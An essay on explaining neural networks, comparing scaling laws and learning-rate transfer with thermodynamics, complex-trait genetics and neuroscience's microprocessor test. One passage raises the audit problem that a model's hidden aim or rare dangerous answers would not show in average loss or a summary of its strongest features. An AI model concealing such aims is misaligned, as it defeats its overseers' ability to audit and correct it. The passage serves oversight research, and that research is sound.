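### Laws without parts

In 1662 Robert Boyle published measurements of air trapped in the closed end of a bent glass tube. He squeezed the air by pouring mercury into the open end, and found that doubling the pressure halved the volume. Boyle wondered whether air might consist of springy particles, like tufts of wool, but the law did not depend on the answer. In 1687 Isaac Newton showed that the law would follow if air were made of motionless particles that repel their neighbours with a force inversely proportional to the distance between them, but air is not made of such particles.

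Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, asked in 1824 how much work any engine could get out of a given amount of heat. Carnot imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to return heat from the condenser to the boiler. If some other engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, put all the heat back and still have work to spare, for ever. Carnot took this to be impossible, so no engine could beat the ideal one, and the limit had to depend only on the two temperatures. Later physicists wrote the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work as

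$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. For a boiler at 150 degrees Celsius (423 kelvin) and a condenser at 20 degrees (293 kelvin), it comes to 31 per cent.

Carnot treated heat as an indestructible fluid that did work by falling from hot to cold, like water turning a mill wheel. James Joule's experiments in the 1840s were evidence against the fluid, because a paddle stirring water warmed it by a fixed amount for each unit of work. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius dropped the fluid, kept Carnot's limit with only a small repair, and rebuilt the theory on two laws. The first is that energy can change form, for instance from heat to work, but the total stays the same. The second is that heat does not pass from a colder body to a hotter one unless something else changes too. Clausius later restated the second law in terms of entropy, a quantity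 that never falls in an isolated system.

### The gas law from colliding molecules

The rival idea was that heat is the motion of molecules. It lets us derive the gas law in a few lines, if we assume the molecules are tiny and exert no forces except when they collide.

Put $N$ molecules of mass $m$ in a cubic box with sides of length $L$. A molecule moving left and right at speed $v_x$ hits the right-hand wall once every $2L/v_x$ seconds. Each time it bounces back, it gives the wall a push of $2mv_x$, so its average force on the wall is $2mv_x$ divided by $2L/v_x$, which is $mv_x^2/L$. To get the pressure, add up the forces from all the molecules and divide by the wall's area, $L^2$. Since $L^3$ is the volume $V$,

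$$PV = Nm\,\overline{v_x^2} = \tfrac{1}{3}Nm\,\overline{v^2}$$

where the bar means an average over all the molecules. The factor of one third appears because no direction is special, so left-and-right motion accounts for a third of the average squared speed.

Like the derivation for the pendulum clock, this one needs a bridge law to connect two vocabularies. The bridge law here is that temperature measures the molecules' average energy of motion: $\tfrac{1}{2}m\overline{v^2} = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$, where $k$ is a constant. Substituting it gives the ideal gas law, $PV = NkT$, which at a fixed temperature is Boyle's law. The derivation doesn't refer to the molecules' shape or chemistry, or to where any particular molecule is.

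In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell worked out how the speeds of the molecules in a gas should vary. Maxwell derived from this that air's resistance to flow should not depend on its density, which seemed surprising. Maxwell and Katherine Maxwell later tested this at home by swinging glass discs in a sealed vessel, and the discs slowed down about as quickly in thin air as in thick. The 1860 paper also reported a failure of the theory. A gas takes more heat to warm up when it is free to expand than when its volume is fixed. For molecules that can spin, the theory predicted a ratio of 1.33 between the two amounts, but the measured value was 1.41. Physicists needed quantum mechanics to explain the difference, so some details of a molecule do not average out.

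### Boltzmann's problem with time

In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann seemed to prove the second law too, by arguing that collisions between molecules can never lower the entropy of a gas. Four years later, Josef Loschmidt objected that Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards. If a gas spread out from the left half of a box and someone then exactly reversed the velocity of every molecule, the gas would retrace its path and gather in the left half again. For every motion that raises entropy, Newton's laws allow one that lowers it, so they cannot by themselves imply that entropy always rises.

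Boltzmann answered in 1877 by counting arrangements. There are 1,024 ways to divide ten molecules between the two halves of a box. Only one puts all ten on the left, while 252 put five on each side. With 100 molecules, the chance of finding them all on the left is about 1 in $10^{30}$, and a litre of air holds about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules. Loschmidt's reversed motions are possible, but they are too small a share of the possible motions for anyone to expect to see one. On this account the second law is overwhelmingly probable rather than certain, so explaining the law also meant correcting it. The reply is incomplete, because the same counting applied to the past implies that entropy was probably higher then too. To avoid this, physicists have to assume that the gas, and ultimately the universe, started in an unusual state of low entropy.

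Some prominent scientists still regarded molecules as a convenient fiction. From 1908, Jean Perrin suspended equal-sized grains of resin in water and counted them under a microscope. If molecules were knocking the grains about, the grains should thin out with height, as the atmosphere does. Their number halved about every 30 thousandths of a millimetre. Oxygen thins by half about every 5 kilometres, which is about 170 million times as far, so a grain in water had to weigh about 170 million times as much as an oxygen molecule. Perrin knew that each grain weighed about $8 \times 10^{-15}$ grams in water, so he could calculate that 32 grams of oxygen contain between 6 and 7 × $10^{23}$ molecules. This is Avogadro's number, whose modern value is 6.02 × $10^{23}$. Several unrelated methods, including one based on the blue of the sky, gave similar answers. Most of the sceptics then accepted that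 molecules were real, nearly 250 years after Boyle's measurements.

### Scaling laws

The order of discovery is different for neural networks. Physicists had the gas laws and had to guess at the molecules. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* points out that deep learning researchers already know the lowest-level rules exactly. They lack an equivalent of the gas laws.

Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside Boyle's law as simple empirical laws. The quantity that these laws predict is the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that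 encode the tokens themselves. When the models had plenty of data, the loss depended on the number of weights $N$ as

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with a billion weights, so the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 11. For ten billion weights, the loss is 1.99 and the probability is about 1 in 7. Each doubling of the number of weights lowers the loss by 5 per cent, so halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights.

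The shape of the network made little difference, just as the shape of the box makes no difference to the pressure of a gas. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But the law has limits, as Boyle's does. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and researchers often add a constant floor to the formula. The slope also varies from one range to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, not universal theorems.

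Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest to doing for a scaling law what the colliding molecules did for Boyle's. They deal with the case where a shortage of data holds the model back, and their argument is short enough to follow:

1. Tokens that are further apart in a text are less strongly related. At a distance of $n$ tokens, the strength of the relation falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.
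2. A model that has seen $P$ tokens can measure these relations only to within an error of about $P^{-1/2}$. It can therefore use them out to the distance where the relation is as weak as the error, which is $n = P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
3. Seeing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to guess. The uncertainty that a longer context could still remove falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.
4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives a loss, above its floor, that falls as $P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$.

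For a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured $\beta$ as 0.88 and $\gamma$ as 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times as much data should let a model use about 3.7 times as much context and remove about a third of the avoidable loss. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The small language models they trained on both kinds of text agreed well with the predictions.

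This is a real test because they did not fit the exponent to the curve they were trying to predict. Still, they had to estimate $\gamma$ using trained networks, and the useful context in their experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models can take in more than 100,000. Nearly all of the explanation is about language, and its only assumption about the network is that it quickly learns whatever is within its reach. Someone could understand exactly why the loss falls at this rate without knowing a single feature or circuit.

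### Reusing a learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Training is slow if the rate is too low and never converges if it is too high. Engineers find a good value by trial and error, which is far too expensive for the largest models, and the best value for a smaller model used to be an unreliable guide to the best value for a larger one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened the layers of a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 neurons and found that the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold.

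A tiny network shows why. Suppose that it multiplies a number $x$ by $n$ weights $u_i$, one for each neuron, then multiplies each result by a second weight $v_i$ and adds everything up. The $u_i$ start as random numbers with a typical size of 1. A training step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta u_i$ to each $v_i$, where $\theta$ depends on the network's error. This changes the output by

$$\theta x\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_n^2) \approx \theta x n$$

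So the same step moves the output of a 10,000-neuron network 100 times as far as that of a 100-neuron network. Dividing the learning rate for the $v_i$ by $n$ cancels this effect, and the output then moves by about $\theta x$ at any width. Yang and colleagues adjust the rest of the network correspondingly, including the size of its starting weights. The approximation improves with width for the same reason that pressure is steadier in a larger box of gas. The average of the squares typically differs from 1 by 14 per cent with 100 neurons and by 1.4 per cent with 10,000.

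In the largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the main training run.

As with Carnot's engine, practice has run ahead of theory. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of transfer covers only linear networks. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) finds that transfer works well even where the theory's assumptions fail, and traces much of the benefit to the layer that turns tokens into numbers. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the method helps mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight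 decay, a setting that steadily shrinks the weights.

*Quick paper review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, calls this kind of method the notable exception in a field that has produced little of practical use. It adds that engineers could have found even this rule by experiment or with a simple toy model. That is probably fair, given how much the toy model above explains, although simple arguments have been very useful in physics too.

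### Whether weights are like molecules

Physicists could reduce the gas laws to molecules because there are so many molecules and so few kinds. Swapping two nitrogen molecules changes nothing. An average over $N$ independent molecules typically differs from its expected value by about one part in $\sqrt{N}$, which for a litre of air is about one part in 160 billion. The weights of an untrained network are similar because they are independent random numbers. Training makes them depend on the data and on each other, and neurons that have taken on different functions are no longer interchangeable.

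Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*. They trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, then discarded the individual neurons in every layer except the last. For each of these layers they kept only the weights' covariance, a table of how the weights vary together across the population of neurons. They then drew new random neurons that matched the table and aligned each layer with the one before. The original network was right 92 per cent of the time and the redrawn one 85 per cent, or 89 per cent after they retrained the final layer. Most comparable methods that learn no features score below 83 per cent, but one has reached 90, which makes the result less decisive. It still suggests that in these networks, as in a gas, the population matters much more than its individual members.

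The result did not carry over to ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of photographs, where the method failed at the widths people use in practice. Guth and colleagues note that other researchers have found specialised neurons in networks trained on ImageNet. The networks Guth and colleagues used also had fixed filters for edges and textures, which left less to learn. Interchangeability seems to hold when a network is very wide for its task. A language model has to learn so many different things that it may well not be wide enough.

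Some language models even have single weights that matter a great deal, whereas no single molecule matters much to the behavior of a gas. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that OLMo, a family of open models, depends critically on a few "super weights" among its billions. But the effect may not be universal, because setting the largest weights in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to zero did no harm.

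Averaging also leaves more quantities to interpret in a network than in a gas. Averaging over a gas gives a few numbers that physicists already understand, such as temperature and pressure. In one of the experiments by Guth and colleagues, about 30 learned directions carried nearly all the useful information in a layer of 128 neurons, and a researcher would still have to find out what each direction stands for.

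### What the averages leave out

According to *Quick paper review*, Simon and colleagues make a stronger case that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful, but the reviewer remains unconvinced of any of these claims. One complaint is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network, let alone auditing one.

Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that raises its loss by 10 on one token in a million. Its average loss goes up by 0.00001. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the size of a billion-weight model lowers the loss by about 0.12, or 12,000 times as much. Nobody could find the flaw, or one model's false belief or hidden aim, from a scaling curve. A law about averages helps someone decide how large a model to build, but an auditor needs to know about rare cases in one model.

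Simon and colleagues largely concede the point. They expect researchers to study networks at three levels, and they compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. Interpretability sits between the other two levels and connects them. They also accept that meaning is hard to capture in mathematics. Nobody can write a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

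They still expect the physics to help the biology. They hope to use the statistics of the data and the dynamics of training to derive the four assumptions behind work on features and circuits, or to show where those assumptions fail. A derivation could correct an assumption as well as support it, as Boltzmann's derivation of the second law did. For example, if it showed that features are directions only under certain conditions, researchers would know when to distrust a sparse autoencoder.

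Simon and colleagues also want to explain how features and circuits form, which they compare to the role of evolution in biology. Schwann got a similar question wrong when he tried to explain how cells form. Deep linear networks offer a small example of such an explanation, because the theory predicts which patterns a network will learn first.

The history of genetics only modestly supports this division of labour. The laws of thermodynamics apply to every cell, but nobody could have derived the lac operon from them. One of the most useful things genetics got from physics was an instrument, X-ray crystallography. Interpretability has not yet got anything comparable from learning mechanics, and Simon and colleagues still list the formal definition of a feature among their ten open problems.

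## The argument from complex traits: there may be no short explanation

Geneticists can write the genetic code as a table of 64 entries, and physicists can write some laws as a few short equations. Some researchers doubt that a large neural network has such a short explanation. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article on the website AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) describe networks as complex systems, in which many weak connections among a huge number of components produce behaviour that a few components alone would not show. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that AI researchers should also start with a network's large-scale properties.

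One example is a driver who picks one parking space over the one next to it. Sometimes there is a reason, such as the shade of a tree. More often the driver can't give one, because the choice came from many small influences, most of them unconscious. If a network's answers arise the same way, a complete explanation of any one answer would be correct but far too long to use.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that leading models are too large to have short explanations. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billion times less. If anyone could compress a model that far, they say, it would not have needed to be so big. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford describes and then responds to a similar view, that as systems become more complex, faithful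 explanations of them do too, until the explanations are useless.

The argument from size is weaker than it looks. Nobody could shorten a city's telephone directory very much, but anyone can explain in a sentence that it lists names in alphabetical order, with a number next to each. Much of a model's terabyte may likewise consist of facts, in which case a short account of how the model looks them up could be true even though a list of the facts would be very long. The argument from exceptions is harder to answer. A summary keeps the general pattern and drops the odd cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott note that odd cases are often where the risks are.

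They also point to the field's record. Saliency maps barely changed when researchers set layers of a network to random values, so they can't have shown much of what the network had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different collection of text. A team at Google DeepMind took months to find which parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, were involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results.

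Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". This seems too harsh, even given the evidence available in May 2025. They don't discuss Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had come out less than two months earlier.

### Organised and disorganised complexity

The idea that some systems are too complex for the usual methods is older than neural networks. Weaver (1948), in *Science and Complexity*, explained it with a billiard table. The motion of one ball is a problem of simplicity, which nineteenth-century mechanics handles well. Ten or fifteen balls are too many to follow. With millions of balls the problem becomes easier again, because a physicist can ignore individual balls and calculate averages, such as how many hit a stretch of the rail each second. Weaver called this disorganised complexity. Gases are the standard case,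 but life insurance works the same way, since a company can estimate well how many customers will die in a given period without knowing when any one of them will.

The averages are reliable only if the balls move haphazardly. If someone lines them up along one rail and sends them all straight across the table, they never collide with each other, and a formula for the average number of collisions gives the wrong answer. Weaver used the term "organised complexity" for problems with many variables whose arrangement matters. The methods that work on one ball can't handle that many variables, and the methods that work on millions fail when the variables are so ordered.

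By this classification, an untrained network is disorganised because its weights are random, and training organises it. A trained language model is therefore one of the problems on which Weaver thought science had made the least progress.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would put it roughly there, but that does not settle the argument in their favour. Weaver's examples of organised complexity included what a gene is and how living things copy their molecular patterns, and biologists had short answers to both within 20 years. His other examples included the price of wheat and the biochemistry of ageing, which still have no short answers.

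### Genes for depression

Genetics is a good test of the sceptics' case, because geneticists found short explanations for some traits but not others. Hendrycks and Hiscott do not make this comparison.

In the early 1900s, biologists who followed Mendel studied traits that come in distinct forms. Their rivals studied traits such as height, which vary continuously and didn't seem to fit Mendel's rules. In 1918 Ronald Fisher showed that the rules could account for both. If many genes follow the rules and each adds or subtracts a little, the totals form a smooth bell curve. Fisher's argument didn't establish how many genes affect any real trait, and most geneticists guessed low. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) cites a 1999 study of autism which suggested that 15 or more locations in the genome were involved, a number that seemed strikingly high at the time.

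Depression looked like a promising subject for geneticists. Twin studies put its heritability, the share of the variation that comes from genetic differences, at about 37 per cent, and researchers had a theory about which genes to study. They thought the chemical messenger serotonin was important in depression, so many studied the gene for a protein that transports it. A stretch of DNA that helps control this gene comes in a long and a short version. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people with the short version, and by 2018 their paper had more than 8,000 citations. Geneticists call a gene a candidate gene when they choose it in advance because its function makes it plausible. By 2013 they had tested almost 200 candidate genes for depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*.

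Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested the 18 most popular candidate genes, those that had featured in at least ten papers on depression. They worked on a much larger scale, with samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people, and registered their analysis in advance. They tried eight measures of depression and several kinds of hardship that might bring out a gene's effect. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. One variant had a tiny effect on one measure, and one gene stood out in one sample but not in the other. The serotonin gene showed no clear effect, even among people who had suffered trauma as children.

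Poor measurement probably doesn't explain this. In the same data, people with childhood trauma had about 66 per cent higher odds of depression. Simulations showed that even if half of the diagnoses had been assigned at random, the study would almost certainly have found effects large enough for the earlier studies to detect. Border and colleagues concluded that the earlier findings were probably false positives. The senior author, Matthew Keller, explained in CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that depression is still heritable, but through a great many variants that each have a tiny effect.

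### How many people it takes

Suppose that genetic variants account for half of the variation in some trait, and that they all have equal effects. If there are 10 of them, each accounts for a share $R^2$ of 0.05. If there are 10,000, each accounts for 0.00005. In a study of $n$ people, the expected strength of the signal from one variant is

$$\frac{nR^2}{1-R^2}$$

according to Visscher, Wray and colleagues (2017), in *10 Years of GWAS Discovery*. (GWAS stands for genome-wide association study.) Such a study doesn't start with a favourite gene. It looks at variants across the whole genome, often a million or more, and tests every one.

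With so many tests, geneticists need a strict threshold. If they accepted any result that chance alone would produce one time in 20, a million tests would give them about 50,000 false hits. They therefore accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests, which requires a signal of about 29.7. A study has an even chance of detecting a variant when the expected signal is equal to the threshold, so the number of people it needs is

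$$n = 29.7 \times \frac{1-R^2}{R^2}$$

This comes to 564 people if there are 10 variants and about 594,000 if there are 10,000.

The last column of the table below applies the looser one-in-20 standard to a study of 345 people. Border and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies of how candidate genes interact with the environment, in which 345 was the median sample size.

| Variants that share half the variation | Share for each | People needed for an even chance of finding a given one | Chance of a positive result with 345 people |
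|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 600 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 6,000 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 60,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 600,000 | 5.2% |

If depression had depended on 10 variants, a study of 345 people would have been plenty. With 10,000 variants, a study of that size would get a positive result 5.2 per cent of the time for a real variant and 5 per cent of the time for an irrelevant one, so a positive result would be almost no evidence that the variant was real. Selective publication made the published results even less reliable. In the same review, 96 per cent of new findings were positive, compared with 27 per cent of attempts to repeat earlier ones.

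The calculation assumes that the effects add up, that the people are unrelated, and that the study measures both the trait and the variant accurately. Real effects are also unequal, so the largest are found early, and finding the smallest may require studying millions of people.

Studies of candidate genes continue to appear. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers studies that mostly examine whether exercise matters more for people with certain genes. It warns that any one common variant is unlikely to have a large and dependable effect.

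### Height

Height became the model for traits of this kind because it is easy to measure and highly heritable. In 2008 geneticists knew of 40 relevant variants, which explained about 5 per cent of height's heritability. By 2014 they knew of about 700, which explained more than 20 per cent. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues combined data on 5.4 million people and found 12,111. Abdellaoui, Yengo and colleagues (2023), in *15 years of GWAS discovery*, report that these variants predict about 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, which is close to the most that common variants could explain.

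Boyle and colleagues had already argued that the true number is much larger. Using data from an earlier study, they estimated that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height. A typical variant was associated with a height difference of only 0.14 millimetres.

They proposed the omnigenic model to explain this, in which a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. But genes regulate each other through densely connected networks, so nearly every gene active in the relevant tissue is only a few steps from a core gene and slightly influences it. These peripheral genes may outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1. If each accounted for only a twentieth as much variation as a core gene, together they would still account for five times as much as all the core genes.

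Their evidence from schizophrenia fits this picture. As expected, genes active mainly in tissues other than the brain contributed little or nothing to its heritability. But genes active throughout the body contributed more in total than genes active mainly in the brain, because there are more of them. In a later response, *Omnigenic Model*, Boyle and colleagues wrote that geneticists can no longer expect every variant that affects disease risk to do so in a straightforward way.

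The model is still a hypothesis, although *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) has since given it a mathematical form. The 2022 study found common variants for height in only about 21 per cent of the genome, which suggests they are more clustered than Boyle and colleagues had estimated. Even so, height has 12,111 known causes, too many for a short list.

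Growth itself can still be explained. Studies of this kind explain why one person is taller than another, but a biologist can understand how bones lengthen without knowing why people's heights differ. Interpretability researchers mostly want to know how a network arrives at an answer, which is closer to asking how bones lengthen. The comparison with height is a problem for them only if they trace an answer and find thousands of small contributions, with none that stands out.

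### What geneticists kept

Geneticists can predict a trait like height by adding up small effects that they don't understand. For each variant, they count how many copies a person carries of the version linked to greater height (zero, one or two) and multiply that count by the variant's estimated effect. The sum is the person's score. Abdellaoui and colleagues report that people with the highest scores are on average about 23 centimetres taller than people with the lowest. Predictions for individuals are much less precise. Abdellaoui and colleagues take the standard deviation of height to be 6.5 centimetres. If a score accounts for 40 per cent of the variation, the standard deviation among people with the same score is still $6.5 \times \sqrt{0.6}$, or 5.0 centimetres, so a prediction can be 10 centimetres too high or too low.

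The scores are also often less accurate for people outside the population they came from, and in 2021 about 86 per cent of the people in genome-wide studies had European ancestry. Scores for how long people stay in education lose about half of their predictive power when comparing members of the same family, partly because the scores also reflect differences in family circumstances.

Representation engineering, the top-down method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, resembles these scores. Researchers look for a pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken it. A simple way to measure how much of the pattern is present is to multiply each activation by a number and add up the results, as with height. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the method has made models more honest and harder to attack, though they give no figures. Experience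 with genetic scores suggests that the method could work well without any account of the parts, but might fail on unfamiliar inputs.

Genome-wide studies have also led to a few drugs. Early studies linked variants near the gene TYK2 to lupus, psoriasis and other autoimmune diseases. Deucravacitinib, which targets TYK2, is probably the clearest example of a treatment that came mainly from such studies, according to *Bench Research Informed by GWAS Results*. A variant with a small effect can point to a good target, because it may change a gene's activity only slightly while a drug can block the gene's product almost completely.

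Such successes are uncommon, though. *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* (Huang, McLean and Franke, 2025) cites a review that counted 40 genetic findings that led to new drugs, 36 for rare conditions and only 4 for common diseases.

Single-gene diseases still have short explanations, as the colours of Mendel's peas do, even though we now know that height has thousands of causes. In sickle-cell disease, for example, a change to one base in one gene alters haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, and the altered protein bends red blood cells out of shape.

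### Which behaviours are like height

Some behaviours of language models look more like sickle-cell disease, which is caused by mutations in one gene, than like height, which is influenced by thousands of genetic variants. Lindsey and colleagues changed small groups of features in Haiku, the Texas features in one case and the "known answer" features in another, and each change had a large and recognisable effect.

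The few "super weights" that the OLMo models depend on are a more extreme example of concentration, but a less helpful one. They are like a gene whose loss kills an embryo. We can tell from the embryo's death that the gene is necessary, but we learn very little about what it does.

Other behaviours look more like height. Ameisen and colleagues, for example, could not trace Haiku's use of the word "during" to any single feature. Another example may be DeepMind's finding, mentioned by Hendrycks and Hiscott, that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer. If harmful intent has many small traces in a network, a sum over everything should beat a short list of the strongest features, as it does for height. But the autoencoders' dictionary may instead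 have lacked the right feature.

Nobody knows which kind of behaviour is more common. The success rate reported by Lindsey and colleagues is a poor guide, because the prompts they tried were not a random sample of what the model does. Geneticists learned how unusual single-gene traits are only after they stopped choosing plausible genes and tested the whole genome. Attribution graphs similarly start from every active feature instead of the ones a researcher suspects, but researchers still choose which behaviours to study. A fairer survey would sample behaviours at random and report how much of each one the ten or hundred strongest features account for.

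### Exact interventions and uneven effects

Defenders of interpretability can reply that they don't have the geneticists' problem with sample sizes. A study needs 600,000 people because people differ in thousands of ways at once, which makes the effect of any one variant very hard to see. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same input, changing only one part the second time. Any difference in the output must come from that change, so two runs are enough to measure even a very small effect for that input.

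This is a good reply to the worry about detecting small effects, but it doesn't shorten a list of 10,000 of them. It also works best when effects roughly add up, and the parts may instead interact. Ten thousand parts form about 50 million pairs and 170 billion groups of three. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. If some parts can make up for the loss of others, removing them one at a time will make each look unimportant.

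Another reply is that a small share of the parts may account for most of an effect, and that researchers can encourage this by training networks to be sparse. The evidence from height gives this reply only limited support. The 697 locations that geneticists had found by 2014 explained 16 per cent of the variation in height. If Boyle and colleagues are right that more than 100,000 variants matter, 16 per cent is far more than an equal share for those locations, but well short of most of the variation.

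The reply seems to hold for a narrow behaviour, such as naming a state capital, but is much less convincing for rare exceptions. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer on one input in 10,000. An explanation based on its 100 strongest features could reproduce the model's answers on 99 per cent of inputs and still miss every dangerous answer.

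## The argument from neuroscience: good data and standard methods can mislead

An explanation can be short, fit the data and still be wrong, so some researchers want to test a method on a system they already understand before relying on it for one they don't. *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) credits this idea to a high-school mathematics teacher. Lazebnik studied how cells kill themselves, a subject on which biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year without seeming to understand it any better. To find out why, Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred parts, roughly as many as there are molecules in a fairly complex signalling pathway.

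In the essay, the biologists buy a large supply of identical radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time. Someone finds a wire whose loss stops the music. It leads to a long metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory finds that some radios work without it but need an object made of graphite, the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (An engineer would recognise two aerials for different kinds of broadcast.)

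The biologists end up with a full list of the parts, their connections and what happens when each is missing. They can find and replace a burnt-out part, but they can't fix a radio in which several adjustable parts are set wrongly, because a wrong setting doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. An engineer could, partly because engineers use circuit diagrams that give the relevant quantities for each part. Lazebnik concluded that biology needed a similarly exact language.

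The essay is satire, so it shows only what one biologist thought colleagues would do. Fifteen years later, two researchers ran a real version of the test.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed it under a microscope, traced the connections among its roughly 3,500 transistors (the switches that do the computing), and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. With this simulation, Jonas and Kording could record the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of an animal, and applied the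 standard methods of neuroscience.

Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might add two numbers held in registers, which are small storage locations on the chip. The circuit that does the addition is made of one-bit adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience methods would produce a description like this.

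Neuroscientists often try to learn what a brain area does by studying people or animals with damage to it. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn, by fixing it in the "on" position, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while damaging any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. A careless researcher might conclude that some of those 186 transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong.

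No such transistors exist, because each transistor helps with some simple operation that any program might use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting up. Damaging a transistor needed only for subtraction would then stop Donkey Kong but not the other two, though it would also stop a fourth game that subtracts while starting up. The experiment correctly identified transistors that Donkey Kong needs, but describing them as specific to Donkey Kong would be wrong.

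The other methods gave similar results:

| Method | Finding | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing a transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to particular brightnesses | The five they show have no direct role in setting brightness |
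| Measuring how often transistors switch together | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination overall | The interactions are simple, though the same pattern in brains is often taken as a clue to how neurons interact |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another | Registers influence the accumulator (which holds results), but in Pitfall not the reverse | Influence runs both ways |
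| Summarising all the activity with six patterns | Patterns that match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

These results all look like published neuroscience, and some of them are correct. But someone who had only them would not know that the chip follows a list of instructions.

One reply is that a method that fails on a chip might do better on a brain, because the two are very different. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than transistors, and a brain can often compensate for damage. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising, but they point out that many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small and predictable, has one kind of part, and let them do any experiment they liked.

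The complaint that Jonas and Kording's experiments were crude is harder to dismiss. They call their own use of the methods naïve, and they recorded the chip only while it started up three games, so they missed much of what it can do. If they had made it repeat a single addition, damaging transistors would have revealed which ones addition needs. A researcher who suspected that the chip contained adders could also have searched for one. Jonas and Kording accept both points. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not do so with the approaches the field was using.

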